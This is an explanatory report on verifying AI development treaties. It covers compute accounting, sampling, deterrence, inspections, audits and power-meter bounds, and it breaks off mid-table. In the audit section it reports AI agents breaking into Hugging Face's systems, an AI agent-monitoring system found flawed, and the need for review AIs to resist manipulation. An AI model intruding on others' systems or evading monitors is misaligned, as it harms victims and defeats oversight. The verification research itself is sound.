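# Assurance and secrecy in the verification of AI development: what inspections, taps, telemetry, trusted hardware and recomputation each reveal

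## What a verifier wants to know and what an operator wants to hide

Verification of AI development means checking whether a state or company keeps to limits it has accepted on how it builds and runs AI. Its ideas come from nuclear arms control and cryptography. Most of the work is recent and has not been put into practice. Researchers are designing checks for agreements that rival governments, usually the United States and China, might one day want to sign.

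Suppose an agreement has a single rule, that each side must declare in advance every training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, processors work through huge amounts of text and other data and adjust, step by step, the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write software. Both run on AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic. A cluster is a group of these chips that work together under one owner, and a data centre is a building that can hold several clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two terms. The difference matters because an operator might conceal a cluster inside a known data centre.

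The rule is invented, but similar proposals are common. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement could set the threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a limit on total training computation as one of their test cases. They treat training computation as a rough proxy for danger, and they warn that later agreements may also have to cover inference and post-training (the further rounds that refine a model). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sketches a version in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and computing providers verify the notice before they grant access to their hardware.

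The rule can be put in terms of chips and time. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which 20,000 chips can supply in 145 days. That is close to what Baker and colleagues mean by large-scale AI, which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

The operator runs the chips (technical papers call it the "prover"), and the verifier wants evidence. In a treaty between rivals, each state is both operator and verifier. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its domestic companies. As an operator it tries to break the rules undetected, and as a verifier it tries to steal what it can while checking.

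### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues, who later build six layers of checks on this foundation, divide the verifier's task into four claims. For the training rule they look like this:

1. The declared work ran as described. If the operator reports that a cluster spent the spring training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the chips really did that job and produced that model.
2. The declared work obeys the rules. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as a run that passed the threshold without notice or, under a wider agreement, a model trained on prohibited biological data.
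3. The known chips did nothing else. No declared cluster carried out covert compute, meaning computation that the operator never declared.
4. There are no hidden chips. The operator has no undeclared cluster, and no scattered collection of chips, big enough for a violation.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. An operator who wants to cheat needs only one of them to be false and will sensibly pick the one where detection is least likely, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. The operator might also cheat a little in several places, for example by doing half of a forbidden run on known chips and half on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against this, such as setting the threshold for each claim at half the real limit.

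The natural way to verify how known chips were used is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The register has to account for nearly all of the chips' time. An operator with a million declared chips has nearly 8.8 billion chip-hours to account for in a year, and a forbidden run of 69 million chip-hours would take up only 0.8% of them.

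Bookkeeping cannot detect chips that appear in no register. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings. Covert data centres may be hard to spot, and distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, lets many small facilities act as one. Four sites with 5,000 chips each add up to the 20,000 chips in the example. The supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

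### The operator's secrets

All of this brings the verifier close to things the operator has good reason to protect. The weights are the most valuable. Code and methods come next, including the model's design, the training recipe and the tricks that save computation. A rival who learns these still has to train a model but can skip many failed experiments. Training data is expensive to collect and clean, and its composition reveals part of the recipe.

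Customer records, meaning the questions people ask a model and the answers they get, belong to the users rather than the operator. An operator that lets a foreign government read them betrays those users, even if it supports the treaty. Baker and colleagues therefore count individual privacy as part of confidentiality, alongside company property and state secrets.

The existence of a military or intelligence job can itself be secret. If a verifier learns only that a cluster ran inference at full load on three particular nights, and an operation took place on those nights, the verifier has a clue that the cluster may have supported it. The parties could exempt such work from the agreement, but then a cheater could label a forbidden run as military.

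An operator may also want to hide how many chips it has, where they are and what bottlenecks limit them. Baker and colleagues consider ownership data much less sensitive than data on use, since a competitor cannot do much with a chip count. They concede that an adversary could pick military targets from a list of sites, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more worried, and thinks transparency and security conflict most where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal something strategic. Both are probably right about different cases. A chip count alone reveals little, but combined with load figures and network speeds it would let a rival estimate when the next big model will be ready and whether memory, cabling or electricity is the constraint. The rival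 could then estimate which export control would hurt most.

Stealing a model's weights has no close equivalent in ordinary industrial espionage. An inspector who walks through a missile factory may learn its layout, the pace of work and perhaps the purpose of an odd machine, but the inspector's own country still needs engineers, materials and years to make the missiles. A copied weight file works as well as the original, so whoever holds it has the capability itself and can run the model, given enough chips and suitable software, without paying for the training. The owner may never notice the theft and cannot take the copy back. The only remedy is to train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete.

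The theft can also be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as a typical bandwidth for a link at the edge of a data centre. Such a link could carry the file in 80 seconds, while a leak of one kilobit a second would take some 250 years. Tight limits on outgoing bandwidth therefore protect weights, but they don't protect methods or chip counts, because the idea behind a better training recipe may fit into one sentence and a chip count takes only a few digits.

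### Assurance, disclosure, leakage and intrusion

Judging any check requires four quantities. Assurance is the verifier's justified confidence that it would detect, in time, a violation large enough to matter. Agreed disclosure is the information the check is meant to give the verifier. Leakage is anything else the verifier learns, whether by inference, through a fault or by tampering. Intrusiveness covers the physical access, installed equipment, downtime and changes to working practice that the check requires.

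The four do not lie on one scale, because more openness does not always bring more confidence. For the declared run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the operator could send the verifier its complete training log. This would disclose a great deal with almost no intrusion, but it would hardly raise assurance, because a state can forge a log.

Alternatively, the two sides could set up an auditing environment at the data centre, an isolated group of computers that examines pieces of the log, reruns some of the steps and releases only the word "consistent" or "inconsistent". Intrusion is then high, but disclosure falls to one word and assurance rises. If the verifier has tampered with one of the computers so that the exact timing of its answers carries a few extra bits out of the building, leakage rises while intrusion, disclosure and assurance stay the same. Bargaining theories of arms control centre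 on a trade-off between transparency and security. AI rivals will face one too, but how much security they give up for a given amount of transparency depends on how engineers build the check.

### Fingerprints and random samples

Most designs guard against rewritten logs with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string, or to recover an unknown file from its string. An operator that hands over a record's hash makes a commitment, which fixes the record without revealing it. Months later, the verifier can demand that the record go into the auditing environment, where hashing it again will reveal any alteration. If the operator cannot produce a matching record, Cankaya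 counts the check as failed.

Short records need an extra precaution. If the record contains only a chip count, the verifier can hash every number up to ten million and see which one matches. Cryptographers prevent this by attaching a long random string to the record before they hash it.

A commitment only stops the operator from changing a record later. A record that was false when the operator committed to it will still match its fingerprint, so someone has to test the contents. Because a large operator produces millions of records a day, the practical approach is to test a random sample.

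Let p be the share of records that are false and n the number of records that the verifier draws. A single draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
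|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

If 1% of records are false, a verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%. In general, the number of checks needed for 95% is about three divided by the fraction of records that are false.

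A sample of a given size is equally likely to catch a given rate of misreporting however much data passes through the cluster, an advantage that Cankaya and colleagues stress. But the training rule forbids a run of fixed size, which takes up a smaller share of a larger operator's work, so the verifier needs more checks as the operator grows. With a million chips, the forbidden run occupies 0.8% of a year's chip-hours, and about 380 checks of randomly chosen chip-hours would catch it with 95% probability. With ten million chips, the share falls to 0.08% and the verifier needs about 3,800 checks. Sampling chip-hours rather than jobs also matters, because one huge false job among a thousand small honest ones is only about 0.1% of the jobs, however many chip-hours it uses.

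The formula assumes that the verifier picks records at random and that every check of a false record detects the fault. For the choice to be random, the operator must be unable to foresee or influence it, so it has to commit to all its records before the verifier picks any. If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting a false record, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a 1% rate of false records, and the verifier must double the sample to get back to 95%. If the operator has found a type of forgery that the test never detects, a larger sample will not reveal it.

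The formula also leaves out false alarms. A mismatch can come from deliberate evasion, but Cankaya points out that it can also come from a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, or from audit software that misclassifies an unusual case. If one in a thousand honest records fails for such reasons, a verifier who checks 3,000 records from an innocent operator should expect three false alarms. Sampling also cannot reveal hidden chips, because they leave no records to sample.

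### When cheating does not pay

A detection rate of 95% leaves one cheat in twenty undiscovered. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of opponent the verifier faces, and most writers on the subject would accept it, for a reason they take from cryptography. Cryptographers used to consider mainly two kinds of opponent: the semi-honest one, who follows the procedure but tries to learn from the messages, and the malicious one, who will do anything. Protection against the semi-honest opponent is efficient but weak, and protection against the malicious one is often too inefficient to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) adds a type in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but only if it can get away with it. Aumann and Lindell believe this describes many companies and governments, for which the embarrassment of exposure would be too damaging.

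Aumann and Lindell's definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the adversary follows a strategy that would succeed in cheating with probability q, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × q. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain why the requirement depends on q. A player who behaves honestly 99% of the time can't be caught cheating more than 1% of the time, so a requirement of 50% detection for every strategy would be impossible to meet. They also state that a cheat may succeed, and they guarantee only a fair chance of catching it.

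Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties, arguing that an operator will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the gain. If exposure would do ten times as much harm to the operator as a secret training run is worth, any detection rate above 10% is enough to deter it. Several imperfect checks together may be enough, because a covert cheater, unlike an openly hostile attacker, cannot try again after being caught. Cankaya cautions, however, that a state can rehearse its evasion in private on copies of the verifier's equipment and try only what has worked there.

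The rule depends heavily on whether the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. Aumann and Lindell note that the law deters bank robbers less if they may keep the money when caught, and under their strictest definition a cheat who is caught gains nothing. Let d be the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain. A robber who keeps the money even when caught is deterred if d × C is greater than G. If he loses it when caught, d × C only has to be greater than (1 − d) × G. When C and G are equal, no detection rate short of certainty deters the first robber, while any rate above one half deters the second. In the training example, whether the cheat keeps the gain depends on when the verifier finds the secret run. After two months the verifier can have it stopped, but after six the model is finished.

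The consequences of exposure are also uncertain, because other governments have to believe the accusation. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) names this as a drawback of the original model, in which an honest player can detect cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi extended the model in 2012 to give the honest player a proof that any third party can check. A treaty needs more than such a proof, because an accused state can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly close investigations that must end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

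Deterrence works less well against a verifier who uses the checks to steal than against an operator who cheats. Exposing the theft does not bring back a copied weight file, and a state might accept the scandal to get a sufficiently powerful model. Cankaya would tolerate some unmonitored data passing between the operator and its own chips, provided it is too little for useful covert work, but practically no leakage to the verifier.

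## Inspectors, interviews and resident evaluators

Governments have decades of practice in inspecting one another's weapons sites, and inspection by people needs less new technology than most other checks on AI. But it fits badly with the demand for practically no leakage, because nobody can check what inspectors remember when they leave. The risk is small if they only have to count machines, but they can learn almost everything of value if they have to read code.

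### Inspecting a server hall

No treaty yet sets out how to inspect an AI data centre, but inspectors would probably borrow their steps from nuclear and chemical inspections. A site with the 20,000 chips of the training example would have 2,500 servers in 625 racks, assuming eight chips per server and four servers per rack.

The verifier first gives notice, perhaps a day ahead. A server of this kind weighs more than 100 kilograms, so emptying the hall in that time would mean trucking away at least 250 tonnes. But the operator can stop a job and delete its files in minutes. Short notice therefore protects the chip count but gives almost no protection to evidence about software, unless the operator has already committed to its records. At this stage the verifier reveals more than it learns, because the operator finds out which site the verifier suspects.

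The hosts check the inspectors' identities at the gate, take their phones and assign escorts who stay with them throughout. Baker and colleagues note that escorts have accompanied inspectors in nuclear arms control for decades. The team compares the buildings with a declared floor plan and walks the perimeter, looking for power lines or cables that lead somewhere undeclared. These checks confirm the site's location and boundaries. An attentive inspector will also notice the guard posts, the substation, the cooling plant and the half-built hall next door, which hint at the site's defences and next year's capacity.

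Next the inspectors count the racks and open a random sample of servers to compare serial numbers with the register. If 1% of the 2,500 servers didn't match the register, the sampling formula implies that opening about 300 would very probably reveal at least one mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest using identifiers that are hard to fake and supplementing the visits with video cameras. The count shows that the declared chips are where the operator said they were. The inspectors also see which generations of chip the operator owns, who supplied them and how many servers are out for repair. The number out for repair hints at how smoothly a long training run can proceed.

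Checking the cabling shows which chips can work together. A hall wired as 40 separate groups of 500 chips is poorly suited to one big run, so the wiring is directly relevant to the training rule. But the network layout is a trade secret, because it suggests how the operator divides a model among its chips. Seals reveal much less. An inspector fixes a numbered, tamper-evident seal to a cabinet or an unused port. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the operator could not have copied it, nobody has opened the cabinet or used the port since the last one.

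The team may then pick a few machines to examine more closely and check whether the hardware and its basic software match the declaration. A machine in use may hold model weights and customer data in its memory, so the operator will want to clear the memory first. The team can then still check the hardware and basic software, but can no longer tell what the machine was doing.

Inspectors need the logs, which they can check against the operator's earlier commitments and search for unexplained chip-hours. A clean result shows that the records are complete and unaltered, but not that they are true. Even a bare list of jobs reveals how many runs failed and how the operator splits its chips between research and customers.

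Finally, the inspectors write their report, and the hosts read the draft and object to anything outside the agreed scope. The agreed disclosure can be as short as "declaration confirmed", but when the inspectors return home, their own government can ask them about anything else they learned.

A visit like this gives good assurance about the number and location of known chips but very little about what they were used for. Inspectors can't find a hidden site this way unless something gives them a reason to look there.

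### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict at chemical plants, whose owners want to protect their recipes. A member state can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no state has yet used this right, so the rules are untested in a real dispute between rivals.

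The convention's Verification Annex allows the host to manage access on such a visit. The two sides negotiate where the team will go and what it will do there, which in practice fixes a route through the plant. The host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld has no connection with the suspected violation.

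Much of this would work in a server hall. The operator can cover rack labels and cable panels, switch off status screens and agree on a path along the aisles. The inspectors then pick rows at random, and the operator uncovers only those. An operator that refuses to open a room containing a military system can offer evidence that the room has too little computing power to matter. Four hundred chips of the kind in the training example, running for a year, deliver about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. The operator would only have to prove that the room holds no more than 400 such chips and has no fast connection to the rest of the hall. The room's power supply and outgoing cables can provide much of the evidence for both.

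Chemical inspection is a poor model when the secret is software. A chemist can confirm that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its pesticide, but in a training script the lines that show how large a run was are mixed in with the lines that make up the training recipe. If the operator redacts the sensitive lines, it can also hide a violation.

Nerve agents also leave traces in pipes and drains after the owner has cleaned up, whereas a wiped chip carries no trace of last month's job. Choosing rooms to inspect at random assumes that their contents stay there. But a training run can move to another building over the network while inspectors are still arriving, and an engineer's laptop in an ordinary office may be able to open files from any of the company's sites. Managed access can therefore protect an operator during a chip count, but it can't make a code inspection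 both safe and informative.

### Asking the people who work there

Verifiers could instead rely on what employees know. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, all of which exploit the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding those at Microsoft), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Any of these people might reveal a violation, as might technicians who helped tamper with a monitoring device.

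The whistleblower programme they describe would let employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims to the verifier, so that an engineer who knows of a second cluster could notice that it was not declared. Employees would also regularly meet the verifier's staff in person. If every employee attends these meetings, attendance does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Scher also proposes paying and protecting informants. The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could do the same and also offer asylum to the informant's family.

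Interviews are meant to catch employees who accidentally reveal a violation, for instance when two accounts of the same month don't match. To limit disclosure, Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance. They decline to recommend better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Scher lists lie detection as an option but concedes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable screening tools.

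These methods are cheap, familiar and ready to use at short notice, but their strength is uncertain because it depends on who takes part in the violation. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. The chance is probably lower still for a determined state, which would choose the 20 for their loyalty and keep them under surveillance. Automation shrinks the group further, though Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, builders and overseers even if AI takes over the engineering. They also raise the idea of training the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations, though the humans in charge could remove that behaviour.

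In principle, a whistleblower discloses only that a violation has taken place, and Scher counts whistleblowing among the least invasive measures. The risk of leaks comes from private meetings, where a foreign official could try to recruit an engineer with access to model weights as a spy.

### Watching researchers at work

A verifier can check a limit on large training runs by concentrating on big clusters and leaving most researchers alone, but a ban on certain kinds of research requires wider monitoring. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 AI chips. No known method would reliably find every cluster of that size, so a verifier has to watch people and what they write.

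Scher catalogues 28 possible measures for this purpose and ranks them informally by their benefits and drawbacks, including loss of privacy. For organisations that have declared themselves, automated code review ranks first. An AI system would read all code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings that bear on the rules. Full-time resident auditors rank second. They would be modelled on the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Monitoring software on researchers' work devices, overseen by outside inspectors, ranks third. Companies and secret services already run such software on their own staff, but letting foreign or international inspectors see the results would be new.

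The harshest measure on the list for these organisations, which is also ranked last, would require researchers to work only in secured rooms without personal devices. The authorities would check door records and network activity for signs of a second, secret job. Classifiers could also scan AI models' prompts and answers to detect people or AI systems doing forbidden research. That would extend monitoring from a few tens of thousands of specialists to everyone who uses the models.

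Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and surveillance beyond the agreement. Scher prefers automated checks that call in a human only when necessary. That preference seems right, but it doesn't remove the danger, because software that searches every researcher's files for forbidden algorithms can be reconfigured to search for forbidden opinions, and the host government is often the party most tempted to do this.

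### Company audits as a test of access

Nobody has tried these measures between rival states, but AI companies have begun to admit outside auditors. The terms of those audits show which secrets operators will share voluntarily.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in the field growing, but they openly state what each level fails to catch.

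| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of chip allocation; interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
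| 3, high | Years of full access to all models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, tamper-evident logging; inspection of weights and training data; short-notice site visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

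The first two levels are of little use for the training rule because both can miss an undisclosed run. Brundage and colleagues say that even at the third level, a very sceptical party would not rely on the result when the stakes are very high, and a rival state is such a party. They call the fourth level "treaty-grade" and say it is infeasible today but possible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. It relies heavily on signed statements from hardware and on cryptographic logs, so letting people read more is not enough to provide the highest assurance.

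Most assessments so far sit near the bottom of the table. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which weakens their conclusions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, got better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. These companies are competitors, and each shared material with METR that it would not show the others.

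### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since granted rather different things.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that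 the company encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues and compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Its choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator has drawn criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

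OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promises each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, "based on what each evaluation needs". The individual agreements are narrower. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff the team can speak to. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the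 agreements but concludes that they fall well short of employee-level access, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The published terms support that conclusion.

OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Under one clause, outside auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The clause doesn't specify which files, systems or employees an auditor may see, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. An auditor may therefore see whatever its contract with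 the company allows.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture matters particularly for a treaty, because the number of operations in a training run depends on the model's size and design as well as the amount of data. A verifier of the training rule would therefore need some of the information that Anthropic, the most open company, withholds from its most trusted evaluator. The same facts are both valuable property and evidence of risk, and this overlap has led to disputes and redactions, according to a person familiar with past dealings cited by Reuters.

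### Whether people can forget what they have seen

AI companies fear that evaluators will take what they learn to competitors, and the fear is greater between states. Brundage and colleagues propose binding auditors with nondisclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions, but no court can undo an inspector's disclosure to an intelligence service. An inspector can't memorise a model's weights but can easily remember a training method and report it.

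Escorts and device rules are the usual safeguards, and companies already use them. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that both had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary with redactions, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material. Baker and colleagues would add searches at the exit and a room that blocks radio signals. These measures stop copying, but inspectors can still remember what they see.

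Operators can also demand a say in who inspects them, and OpenAI in many cases approves the members of its assessors' teams. Vetting may keep out a known spy, but it also lets the operator turn away the most capable inspector. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's sensible compromise, states may reject individual inspectors from a standing list, but a state can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection.

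The convention also bars nationals of the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams. A mixed team of outsiders would make it harder for secrets to pass directly to a rival's intelligence service, if enough neutral experts exist in a field that American and Chinese organisations dominate. Dividing the work also helps, because no single inspector sees the whole design. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of "clean teams" from company mergers, where a few people see confidential material and take no part in decisions that might exploit it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. But a small neutral body becomes a target itself. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for public models and probed its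 systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The remaining option is to let software do the sensitive reading, so that inspectors receive only a verdict. Scher sees two difficulties with automated code review. Inspectors have to be sure that it examines the right code every time, and the reviewing AI must be competent and resistant to manipulation. The competence problem has already come up in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In a company audit, a human can correct such an error by checking the original transcripts, but inspectors under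 a treaty that shows them only the verdict could not, and the error might lead to an accusation against a rival state.

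## Power meters and usage telemetry

A sensor that records only electricity avoids the risk that an inspector will remember a training recipe and disclose it. Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a cluster's power draw is evidence of how much work it did, and a verifier can measure it without reading any code. Baker and colleagues therefore include analogue sensors, such as power meters, as one of their six layers of verification. Recent measurements suggest that such sensors are poor at measuring how much a chip computed but fairly good at identifying what kind of work it was doing.

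### Whose readings

Telemetry means routine measurements of chips in use, and the cheapest kind comes from the chips themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings from Nvidia's management software: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data passes to and from the host computer. Sampling them once a second needs no new equipment and doesn't slow the chip. The readings contain no weights, code or customer text, but they show how hard each chip is working each second.

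The operator's own software collects these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent the figures or replay a recording of permitted work, and better analysis would not help. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents this, in effect chips that authenticate their own readings. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tries to avoid the problem by measuring a chip's timing and memory behaviour, which may stay informative even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host.

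A separate meter measures electricity use without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a current probe around the cables that feed a single chip, and a coarser meter could sit on the main cable of a rack or a building. Such a meter reveals only current or power over time. The operator can't edit the readings, although it still controls everything behind the meter. But the verifier could now falsify evidence or supply a meter that secretly records faster than agreed, so both sides have to vet the device. Separate metering is also more intrusive, and Gargiulo and Kulp think probes on individual chips would probably require the regulator to monitor the site continuously.

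### How much hidden work an energy total allows

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much undeclared computation a trusted meter can rule out. Suppose that over some period the operator declares D operations, and that the chip may also have run H hidden ones. The meter records the total energy E:

E = r × D + q × H + E₀

Here r is the average energy per declared operation, and q is the average energy per hidden operation. E₀ is the overhead energy used for idling, electrical leakage and cooling, regardless of what the chip computes.

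The verifier sees only E and D. It can't look up r in a data sheet, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format (16-bit or 8-bit, for example), the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and its voltage. Measurements on similar chips give only a range for r, from r_low to r_high. The overhead likewise lies between E₀_low and E₀_high, and a hidden operation uses at least q_low.

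A verifier who doesn't want to accuse honest operators can raise an alarm only when E exceeds the most that honest work could have used, which is r_high × D + E₀_high. If the declared work really cost r_low per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, hidden work can use up the difference:

H ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + (E₀_high − E₀_low)] / q_low

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Let F be the chip's top speed in the declared number format and T the length of the period, so that its capacity is F × T operations. The declared work takes up a share h = D / (F × T) of that capacity. If hidden work can run γ times as fast as F because it uses a shorter number format, then

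H ≤ (1 − h) × γ × F × T

The smaller of the two limits applies. Kimpson and colleagues divide it by the capacity F × T and call the result β. As the operator declares more work, the energy limit rises because the uncertainty about energy grows, and the time limit falls because less time is free. β is therefore largest where the two limits are equal.

The measurements come from the A100, a data-centre chip whose design Nvidia published in 2020. Its top speed F in 16-bit format is 312 trillion operations a second. A declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the overhead was between 59.8 and 101.0 watts. A hidden 8-bit operation used at least 0.51 picojoules, and γ is 2.

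If declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity for one second, it amounts to 131 trillion operations. The energy each operation uses is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, which comes to 143 joules in total, and uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 joules. Those 184 joules could power about 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The remaining 0.58 seconds has room for about 362 trillion, so the energy and time limits are nearly equal. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire capacity in the declared format, which is 312 trillion operations per second (β = 361/312 = 1.16).

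This is the worst case over every possible value of h, and it assumes that all the unknowns take their least favourable values at once, which may not happen on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a second A100, on which undeclared work worth 0.41 of capacity stayed below the alarm threshold. The true worst case for this chip and meter lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too high for a verifier to rely on the meter.

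The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm. D must also count every operation the hardware executed, including those that training software often repeats to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator leaves out these repeats and declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who compared that declaration with a power meter reading might wrongly conclude that an honest operator was cheating.

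### Narrowing the gap

Kimpson and colleagues then add conditions one at a time. In the table, each row keeps the conditions above it.

| Added condition | What the operator must disclose or the verifier must accept | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
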